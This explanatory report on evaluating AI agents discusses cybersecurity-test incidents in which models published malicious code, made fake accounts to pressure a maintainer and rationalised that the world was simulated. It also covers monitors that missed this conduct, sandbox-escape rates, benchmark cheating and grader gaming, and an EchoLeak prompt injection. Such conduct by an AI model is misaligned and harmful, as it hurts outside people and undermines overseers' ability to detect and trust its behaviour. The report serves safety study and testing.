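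The models went wrong in different ways in the four cases, although the cases look alike from outside. Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository, kept describing the internet as simulated despite strong evidence that it was real. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise a real system. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, although it usually carried on when the researchers reran that part of the transcript. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried several times to abandon its task.

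Anthropic's pre-release tests had found milder versions of both problems. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing after describing it as unethical. But the tests did not predict anything this severe. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now thinks that leaving out the training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. As with GPT-4o, the developers had a weak sign of trouble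 but followed the clear preference of the people who tried the model.

### A replay in which the facts made no difference

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Its staff had deliberately given the models internet access. The security team noticed unusual data transfers and then discovered the agents' actions, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

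Axios reported that the institute initially couldn't tell how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). To find out whether this belief mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

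On long tasks, agents periodically summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the task.

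With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate didn't fall. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run, though the researchers counted either preparing for an attack or carrying one out as continuing.

They then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, and it continued in only three of 25 runs. Even three is worrying, but the prohibition worked much better than facts about who might be hurt, which stopped none of the attacks. In Anthropic's own incident, Mythos 5 did stop when it had unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, so whether such facts stop the model may depend on the situation.

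The replay is evidence against using a model's answers about what is right to predict what it will do. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. However, the result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models.

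Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In 12 percent of its answers, it treated the 2026 date as evidence of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they didn't have the training data to check.

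### Two tests of the same conduct

Both organisations then built simulations to measure how common such behaviour was. The UK researchers wrote 100 scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic ran 150 simulated exercises per model and counted any severely harmful action, which could include creating a fake identity or deceiving someone.

| Model | UK institute: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
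|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Both tests show that Mythos 5 was by far the worst of these models. But newer models misbehaved in a third of runs in one test and hardly ever in the other. Anthropic's broader definition explains some of the gap, and Opus 4.8 often ran out of space in the UK test before it could finish. Neither test can predict how often models will misbehave in deployment, because nobody knows how often real users put a model in situations like these. Anthropic also warns that its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour.

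Even the ranking of models can change with the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did something severely harmful in 27 percent of the cybersecurity runs, far less often than Mythos 5. But in a test that gave models ordinary software and data work in a restricted environment, Sonnet 4.6 tried to break out in 70 percent of runs, compared with 59 percent for Mythos 5.

### When a model recognises the test

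Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that suspects someone is checking its conduct may behave better than it would in use. A related problem, simulation awareness, can have the opposite effect. A model that thinks the people and systems around it are fake may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

Two invented models show how misleading this can be.

| | Model A behaves better when it suspects a test | Model B behaves worse when it suspects a simulation |
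|---|---|---|
| Misconduct when it has the suspicion | 0% | 30% |
| Misconduct otherwise | 5% | 1% |
| Has the suspicion in the test | 90% of runs | 80% of runs |
| **Misconduct in the test** | **0.5%** | **24.2%** |
| Has the suspicion in real use | 5% of runs | 1% of runs |
| **Misconduct in real use** | **4.75%** | **1.29%** |

Model A looks almost 50 times safer than model B in the test, but misbehaves more than three times as often in use. An evaluator who knew all the percentages could correct for this. In practice, evaluators have to estimate how often a model suspects it is being tested, usually from its written reasoning, which may leave out some of what affects its behaviour. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of the UK runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the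 time. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in the UK scenarios, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the decline came from better behavior and how much from suspicion of a test.

Some of the latest evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a model. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 still sometimes show biased reasoning, though much less often than older models. Those results also come from tests, so part of the improvement could be due to the models recognizing that they are being tested and behaving differently.

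The card for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite, reports a simulation awareness rate of 0.76 percent in the company's internal use. In the UK scenarios, another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. The figures cover different models and measures, but they suggest that simulation awareness can be much more common in simulated tests than in real work. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs, and it might do so less often if it thought the targets were real.

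The 0.76 percent figure also shows that models sometimes call real work a simulation. In the incidents, models attacked real systems after making that mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model said that nothing was real. This is sensible because a model that behaves well only when it correctly identifies its surroundings isn't safe to rely on.

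### Tests built from real conversations

Building a test from real use makes it harder for a model to recognise as a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the final answer from each and has the new model write a replacement. An automated audit searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model counts the familiar kinds. After release, OpenAI makes the same measurements on real conversations and compares them with the forecast.

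The models apparently can't distinguish these simulated conversations from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and nearly all of those from traditional evaluations.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about the use of tools. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual alternative, which is to collect prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, both methods applied and the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, compared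 with seven for the older method. The simulation's forecasts of the rate were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

A much simpler forecast, that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds but no more accurate on average. Many of the rates had barely changed, which favoured the simple forecast. The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases where developers most need a forecast.

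The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to tools behaving differently in the simulation, a problem engineers may be able to fix. In a retrospective test, they also found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are stronger evidence because the researchers finalized them before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

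Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that keep changing. OpenAI replayed 120,000 runs by agents its employees had used, with a second language model imitating the tools. Once that model had access to the original code and records of past tool responses, an automated judge could barely tell the simulated runs from real ones.

A forecast can be accurate even if the grading is wrong. If the grader failed to detect flattery both before and after release, the predicted and measured figures could still match perfectly. The method might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, but only if the audit had flagged it or someone had thought to measure it. The method also replaces one answer at a time, so it could miss misbehaviour that develops over a long conversation. The main study excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, where models may behave differently.

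Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried the method with WildChat, the public collection that Potts and Sudhof used. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is fairly good given that the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and it means independent researchers could roughly check a company's forecasts.

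### Conduct too rare or too serious to wait for

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It gives the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A sample of one million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of including it, but if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, it would happen about 50 times a week. The company could wait for reports and then fix the failure if it were a flattering remark, but it couldn't reasonably wait if it were an attack on a hospital's computers.

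Developers therefore look for severe misconduct by creating situations likely to provoke it. Such tests show that a model can behave in a certain way, but they don't estimate how often it will. They have sometimes caught problems in advance. Anthropic's tests found biased reasoning and recklessness before the incidents, but badly underestimated how serious the consequences could be.

Models' behaviour in use has also resembled what researchers provoke in simulations. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected code from an autonomous agent built on OpenClaw, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Anthropic calls this a real-world warning sign of "agentic misalignment", behaviour that its researchers look for under controlled conditions. The resemblance suggests that these simulations can reveal real dangers, but to forecast the behaviour,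 researchers would also have to specify when or how often it would occur.

Another drawback of waiting for severe misconduct to appear in use is that monitors can miss it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can stop a model while it is working, reliably caught the behaviour, but its engineers had built them with sandbox escapes in mind.

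Severe misconduct in a test should therefore worry developers even if they can't say how often it would happen in use. Good behaviour in a test is less informative, because the model may have recognised the test or the evaluators may have left out a situation where it would misbehave. Tests that provoke dangerous behaviour also need secure environments, since both sets of incidents began as tests and ended up involving real people or companies. The UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

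## Why do benchmark scores overstate readiness, and when do they not?

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that an agent is ready for real work. The scoring may accept bad work, the agent may have found the answers rather than worked them out, and real jobs may be longer or messier than the test. Other benchmark flaws make agents look worse than they are.

### Solutions that pass the tests but fail review

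When maintainers reviewed AI solutions to SWE-bench problems, their approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score, which comes from tests written for each project's own fix. That gap is adjusted for strict reviewing, because the maintainers, who didn't know which solutions came from AI, approved only 68 percent of the human-written ones, all of which their projects had already accepted. The unadjusted gap was about 35 points.

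Some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and better tests could have caught many of these. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. These problems matter to the people who maintain the code but are hard to test for automatically.

The review doesn't show that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. The study also covered only three projects, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

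*SWE-ABS* (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 solutions from the 30 highest-ranked agents, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark. Of these solutions, 2,184 (about 20 percent) failed. In one task, the original tests tried only passwords stored as text, so they accepted 25 solutions that couldn't handle anything else. If the top agent's solutions failed at the average rate, its score would fall from 78.8 percent to about 63.

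The maintainers would presumably have rejected many of the solutions that failed the stronger tests, so adding this loss to the maintainers' 24 points would count those solutions twice. The stronger tests could also be wrong in places, for example by requiring behaviour that nobody had asked for.

### Answers within the agent's reach

Agents sometimes score well without doing the task. NIST, the US standards agency, found examples in the logs of its own tests. Some models looked up walkthroughs of hacking exercises online, which NIST calls solution contamination. Others exploited a weakness in the scoring, for example by disabling the checks inside a program, which NIST calls grader gaming.

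*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a case from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a feature to Open Library, an online book catalogue. The benchmark's designers had built the task from a public code change, and the task's name contained that change's identifier. The model found the change and copied it. It broke no explicit rule, but its score did not show whether it could have written the feature.

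Cheating can greatly inflate benchmark scores. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley built an agent that exploited weaknesses in eight benchmarks. Without solving a single task, it scored 100 percent on six of them, about 98 percent on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73 percent on OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer. This shows how far someone could push a score by cheating, but not how much of any published score comes from cheating.

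Ordinary agents do find some of these shortcuts, though. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public website, describes an audit by the university's researchers of their own GAIA tests. The correct answers were in a folder that the agent could open, the name of the benchmark appeared in file paths, and copies of the questions and answers were online. In many cases, the agent went straight to one of those copies. The researchers closed all three routes before publishing their final results.

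An agent can also fit its work too closely to the examples it sees, without looking up answers. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to build other agents from written requirements, such as an agent that translates scientific papers. For each requirement, the models could test their work on two example cases. The researchers then ran the finished agents on six cases the models had never seen.

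The models built 50 agents from scratch, and 11 scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples at the end of development. Those 11 averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50, so a high score on the examples was no sign that an agent would work.

Overfitting to the examples explains only part of this collapse. One model did write the answers to its two examples into the program, but the unseen cases also covered requirements that the examples left out, and many of the finished agents crashed or ran out of time. Five other tasks, in which the models had to improve an existing agent, give a cleaner comparison because the researchers drew the visible and unseen cases from the same pool. The improved agents gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. In one of these tasks, a model added rules that used keywords to recognise the kinds of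 request in the visible cases. Its agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

The models had only two examples, while a company that tunes its agent on a public benchmark usually has hundreds. More examples should make overfitting harder, but Wang and colleagues saw no improvement when they gave the models four in a small follow-up test.

### Messier tasks than the test

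Benchmark tasks often give the agent exactly what it needs and nothing else. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tried to build a test closer to everyday life. They sorted more than ten million requests to personal assistants into groups and wrote 100 tasks that reflect common ones. A typical task comes with 188 files, including outdated records and sometimes phishing emails.

In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email shows that it is booked for a private party that evening. An agent passes only if it meets every requirement, including safety requirements such as keeping private information out of a reply. Across 19 models and 84,600 attempts, the average pass rate was 42.9 percent. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 62.5 percent.

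ShellBench has no tidy version of its messy tasks, so researchers can't tell how much the mess contributed to these low scores. *AM-Bench* (2026) is better designed for this. It presents each of 48 tasks once with full information and six times with something missing from the request, the guidance or the tools, so researchers can measure the effect of each omission.

Real requests are probably messier than ShellBench's. The researchers discarded groups of requests that weren't coherent, and two senior reviewers had to accept each finished task. In deployment, a customer's request reaches a shop's refund agent without any check for coherence.

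Some benchmarks also leave out requirements that matter in use. If ShellBench had scored only whether the work was correct, the pass rate would have been about 48 percent instead of 43. The agent failed a safety requirement in one of every nine attempts that got everything else right. Many of these failures were omissions, such as a plan for the day that didn't say who would collect a child from school.

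### Steady and erratic agents with the same score

Suppose two agents each score 80 percent. One always succeeds on the same 80 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest. The other has an 80 percent chance of success each time it tries any task. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but would have to check everything the second produced.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is:

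consistency = (2p − 1)²

The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent would therefore score 1, and the erratic one would score (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on a simulation of airline customer service, with five runs per task. They also reworded instructions, made tools fail and asked agents how confident they were. The agents handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to harmless changes of wording. Agents often solved a task in some runs but not in others.

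They conclude that reliability has improved only slightly while accuracy has climbed, but that depends on how one reads their scale. On the Princeton tracker, overall reliability averages about 0.72 for the three least accurate agents and about 0.86 for the four most accurate, which halves the distance from a perfect score. Consistency scores can also mislead. The least accurate agent got only 16.7 percent of its tasks right, yet it was more consistent than ten of the other 14 because it kept failing the same tasks.

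More recently, Koc and colleagues ran every ShellBench task three times in each configuration. The middle column below shows the results expected if GPT-6 Astra had the same 62.5 percent chance of passing on every attempt.

| GPT-6 Astra on three attempts | If every attempt had a 62.5% chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| Some pass and some fail | 70.3% | 26.3% |
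| All three fail | 5.3% | 24.9% |

The model's results were much more consistent than its average score suggests. It passed all three attempts about half the time and failed all three about a quarter of the time. In the remaining quarter, the result changed between attempts. Other coding tests show a similar gap. According to Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete*, models were two to three times as likely to succeed on at least one of three attempts as on all three.

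A pass can also be lucky. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined how coding agents reached passing solutions and separated sound work from chaotic trial and error. The rate of lucky passes ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 percent across eight models. Ranking the models by the quality of their work rather than by pass rate moved some of them by as many as five places. The lucky solutions still passed, so they don't make the score wrong, but they are probably harder to repeat.

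### Long jobs and busy systems

Many benchmark tasks are shorter than the jobs that people want to delegate, and small error rates add up. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time. If a job takes 50 steps, and a single mistake ruins it, the chance of success is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

The same agent would score about 95 percent on a benchmark of five-step tasks. That score would be accurate, but it would poorly predict how the agent performs on the longer job.

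This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, so getting earlier steps right doesn't make an error at the next step less likely. Real mistakes tend to cluster, because a confusing request or a broken tool can spoil many steps at once, and this leaves more runs with no mistakes. In the extreme case, where every mistake fell within 1 percent of the runs, the other 99 percent would succeed.

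It also assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If the agent corrects half its mistakes before they do any damage, only 0.5 percent of steps go wrong for good, which makes a large difference over 50 steps.

| Share of mistakes the agent corrects | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 60.5% |
| Half | 77.8% |
| Nine in ten | 95.1% |

Agents often recover from mistakes, as a model did in one of Roig's spreadsheet tasks, but they have to detect a mistake before they can correct it. An error message makes that easy, but nothing prompts a refund agent to recheck a pending payment it has recorded as paid.

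The evaluation organisation METR studies the effect of task length more directly by estimating a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour.

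This is extraordinary progress, but few employers would accept work that fails half the time. If the risk of failure were the same for every hour of a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed on 90 percent of tasks that take a person about four hours, and on 99 percent of tasks that take about 24 minutes. The risk in real tasks isn't so even, so these figures are rough, but they show how a model can be very capable at long tasks and still not dependable at them.

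A system with a perfect test score can still fail many times in deployment if it handles many requests. Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on 300 requests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, this result would still happen about one time in 20. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n tests without a failure. Here that is 3/300, or 1 percent.

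At 10,000 requests a day, a 1 percent failure rate would mean 100 failures daily. The agent may well be much better than that, but 300 tests are too few to show it. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the shop would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

The rule requires the tests to be independent and to resemble the requests customers will send. If the shop tested 100 requests three times each, it would learn less, because repeated attempts at the same request tend to have the same result. If they always did, the shop would effectively have only 100 tests, and the limit would be 3 percent. The rule doesn't cover failures that the scoring can't detect or that the shop can't reproduce before release.

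### How teams limit the agents they deploy

Many teams don't rely on benchmarks to decide whether an agent is ready. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom described a system in production or in a pilot. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of tasks with expected answers and instead compared versions on live users, collected feedback and monitored the agent at work.

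Some teams had little choice but to work without benchmarks. One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, and its mistakes may come to light only when a payment or a patient's treatment is delayed. Another team adapts its agent so heavily for each client that a single benchmark wouldn't fit every version.

People do much of the checking. Of the 31 survey respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74 percent relied on human reviewers and 52 percent used a language model as a judge. Respondents often combined the two. Two of the interviewed teams send results to an expert when the judge's confidence is low, and also check a random sample of the rest.

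Teams also limit how much an agent does before a person intervenes. In 68 percent of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps on its own. If each step independently has a 99 percent chance of success, a ten-step run succeeds about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for a 50-step run. A person can then correct a mistake before the agent builds on it.

Other limits make mistakes less harmful. One agent that investigates outages writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Some agents can make changes only in an isolated copy, where automatic checks run before anything reaches production. Just over half of the deployed agents serve the company's own employees, who can often spot a mistake and have someone to report it to.

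Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025. Agents have since become able to work alone for much longer, so companies may have relaxed some of these limits. The researchers also recruited partly through their own professional networks and concentrated on systems that had reached users. They recorded teams' practices but not how often their agents failed, so the study can't show how well the limits work. It does show that companies deployed agents before the agents were reliable enough to work unsupervised.

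### When a score is too low

ShellBench's restaurant task is an example of strict scoring. The agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220 times (26 percent). In 518 attempts, they failed only because they didn't name all the files that supported the choice. The request had asked for these sources, and someone who wanted to check the recommendation would need them. For someone who just wanted to know where to eat, the pass rate badly understates how useful the agents were.

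The language model that graded most of ShellBench's tasks was also wrong more often when it marked a requirement as failed than when it marked one as passed. When people graded a sample of the same requirements, they agreed with 186 of the model's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. An agent must meet every requirement, so one wrong fail can make a successful attempt count as a failure. Koc and colleagues didn't have people grade whole attempts, so the effect on the final scores isn't clear.

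Sometimes a broken task makes a score too low. Of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, 24 contained mistakes such as a wrong answer key. Accuracy rose across agents when they kept only the other 26. They also found that their agent had been failing every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing. The audit that found leaked answers, which raise scores, thus also found errors that had lowered them.

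Coding benchmarks can be too strict for much the same reason that they are too lenient. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a code change to check that particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. This seems to have been uncommon in SWE-bench Verified. When maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

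A score also depends on the whole system, not just the model. Koc and colleagues ran almost every model in five different harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and takes action. Among the five best models, changing the harness typically moved the score by 9.6 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 7.9. Longer reasoning could matter even more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 30 percent of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and 49 percent at its highest. A company that sees only the lower score might reject a model that would suit its needs.

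### Ready for which job?

A score overstates capability if the agent can't do what the score implies, as when a model copies a published answer. A score can also measure capability accurately but overstate readiness, because the job requires the agent to succeed more consistently, over more steps or to a higher standard than the test did. The maintainers' review is mostly evidence of this second problem, since some of the rejected code worked and the agents might have fixed much of the rest if they had seen the comments.

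Recent evidence suggests that high benchmark scores reflect a good deal of real ability. METR's researchers found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Those were still controlled tests, but success on real work has also risen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

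These are OpenAI's own estimates, and its researchers decide which tasks to hand over. As they learn what agents are good at, they may choose more suitable tasks, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. But a doubling in seven months is hard to explain if agents are improving only at passing tests.

No single score can establish readiness. In the same figures, the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when they monitored training runs but only 25 percent when they wrote the code that serves models to users. An average would understate their readiness for monitoring and overstate it for writing that code.

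Human supervision can also make results in the field better than a benchmark score suggests. The Rundown AI notes that in an earlier OpenAI report, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention, so that help at least doubled the number of successes. A benchmark that gives an agent one attempt and no help would have counted those tasks as failures. The report also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from its success figures, so its overall success rate may be too high.

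How much supervision an agent needs depends on the job. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant yet unacceptable working alone. Suppose the refund agent gets 90 percent of 10,000 requests right, and a human reviewer catches 80 percent of the mistakes in the results they check.

| How the shop uses the agent (invented figures) | Results a person checks | Mistakes that reach customers |
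|---|---|---|
| The agent works alone | 0 | 1,000 |
| A person checks every result | 10,000 | 200 |
| A person checks the fifth of results the agent is least sure of, which contain 70% of the mistakes | 2,000 | 440 |
| The same, but the agent's confidence is no guide, so they contain only 20% of the mistakes | 2,000 | 840 |

The agent has the same score in every row. Selective checking saves a lot of work, but only if the agent is reliably less confident when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had become better at signaling their mistakes this way in customer service, but not on GAIA's more open-ended tasks. The 80 percent catch rate is optimistic if the reviewer is tired or the mistakes look plausible, and a reviewer who approves every refund without reading it would catch none.

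The shop also has to compare the agent with the employees who handle refunds now. If they mishandle 3 percent of refunds, an agent with full checking, which mishandles 2 percent, could be an improvement. But the size of the mistakes matters as well as their number. An agent that rarely fails but occasionally refunds $12,500 instead of $12.50 could lose the shop more money than the employees' mistakes do.

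## How should field failures change tests and release decisions?

Extra reviewers can keep mistakes from reaching customers, but the mistakes will recur unless someone also changes the agent and its tests. Tests built from past failures are good at stopping repeats, as Wu's audit suggested.

### From a bug report to a test

Many applications reach language models through a gateway, a service that passes requests to several model providers and returns their answers. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes five ways gateways fail and provides scripts that reproduce three. One of the five began with a bug report about LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway. When a model made two tool calls at once, such as requests to open two files, the gateway labelled both as call 0. The application then joined them into one malformed request and saved it in the conversation history. The error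 appeared only on the next turn and looked like a network problem.

Whoever receives a report like this should first save the evidence, before a restart or attempted fix destroys it. The decisive evidence here was the raw data stream from the gateway, which a developer had inspected by hand. A log of finished messages would have contained the malformed request but not the wrong labels. If an agent is involved, the team should also save its memory, its settings, and the state of any files or accounts it used, because a second run may go differently.

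The next step is to find the mechanism, which may lie well before the first visible error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that surfaces only when later steps fail their tests, and warns against inspecting only the last few steps. In the LiteLLM case, the software running the model numbered the calls correctly, but the gateway restarted its own count with every piece of the stream. The bug was easy to miss because a call made on its own should be number 0 anyway.

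Engineers then reproduce the failure in the smallest case that still shows it. Pandey and Singh adapted the original reporter's script to run on a saved copy of the stream, so anyone can trigger the error without a model or a live server.

Some failures need a heavy load even in their smallest case. In another of the five, a program kept the histories of all its conversations in one shared place. While it waited for the model to answer one conversation, others changed the shared history, so the model received fragments of the wrong conversations. The system scored almost perfectly on a measure of continuity with five conversations at a time, but only about 28 percent with 100, although every request returned a success code. This happened in the researchers' own test software, so it isn't a field failure, but a live gateway that stored histories the same way could mix up its customers' conversations.

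A reproduction covers one case, but the team needs a test for the whole category. If engineers only replayed the original stream, a gateway could pass by handling two calls correctly and still garble three. A better test checks a general rule, in this case that every tool call leaves the gateway with the same contents it had on arrival. A program can then generate hundreds of streams, with different numbers of calls split up in different ways, and check each one against that rule. *ProbeAgent* (2026) automates a similar step for agents by using explanations of observed failures to write executable tests for related failures.

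Finally, the team should break the system on purpose and confirm that the test fails. For the LiteLLM bug, that means putting the old counter back. It's also worth introducing a different fault from the same category, such as losing part of a call, in case the test catches only the original bug. Wu found the 67 empty checks this way.

Engineers can also test for failures that nobody has reported. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) takes requirements from the documentation of agent frameworks and hosting platforms, then checks whether ordinary events such as restarts and shutdowns violate them. Pandey and Singh simulated a brief outage for 100 agents that all waited the same fixed time before retrying. The agents retried together and overloaded the provider each time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. Pandey and Singh's script runs this version alongside a corrected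 one, in which the waits grow longer and vary at random.

These reproductions are more convincing than the general claims in *Failure Atlas*. Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe gateway failures are silent, but only two of the five they describe are silent, and they didn't measure severity. One of the loud failures could permanently block a customer's access key. They also state that no layer of the software fails only loudly or only silently, but their examples show only one kind of failure in each of the four layers they cover.

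### What belongs in an incident record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. The table applies this list to a hypothetical case in which the refund agent gives a false confirmation, and adds the harm and how the failure was discovered.

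| Part of the record | What to include | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Prompts, outside information, written reasoning, actions and times | The payment service's "pending" status, and the agent's note that the refund was complete |
| System | Exact model and version, settings, recent changes | New instructions two days earlier |
| Tools | Version, permissions, errors, and state before and after use | Payment service, with permission to send up to $500 |
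| Harm | What should have happened, who was affected, whether anyone has put it right | One customer, who received the money four days late |
| Discovery | When the failure began, when someone noticed it, who noticed and how | The customer complained after three days, and no alarm had sounded |

The details of an incident matter because similar incidents can need different remedies. Ezell and colleagues distinguish three types of cause: system factors, such as training or standing instructions; contextual factors, such as a malicious web page; and cognitive errors, which are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. One incident can involve all three. In EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public accounts don't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for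 a trusted request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The model's written reasoning, if accurate, might help settle this.

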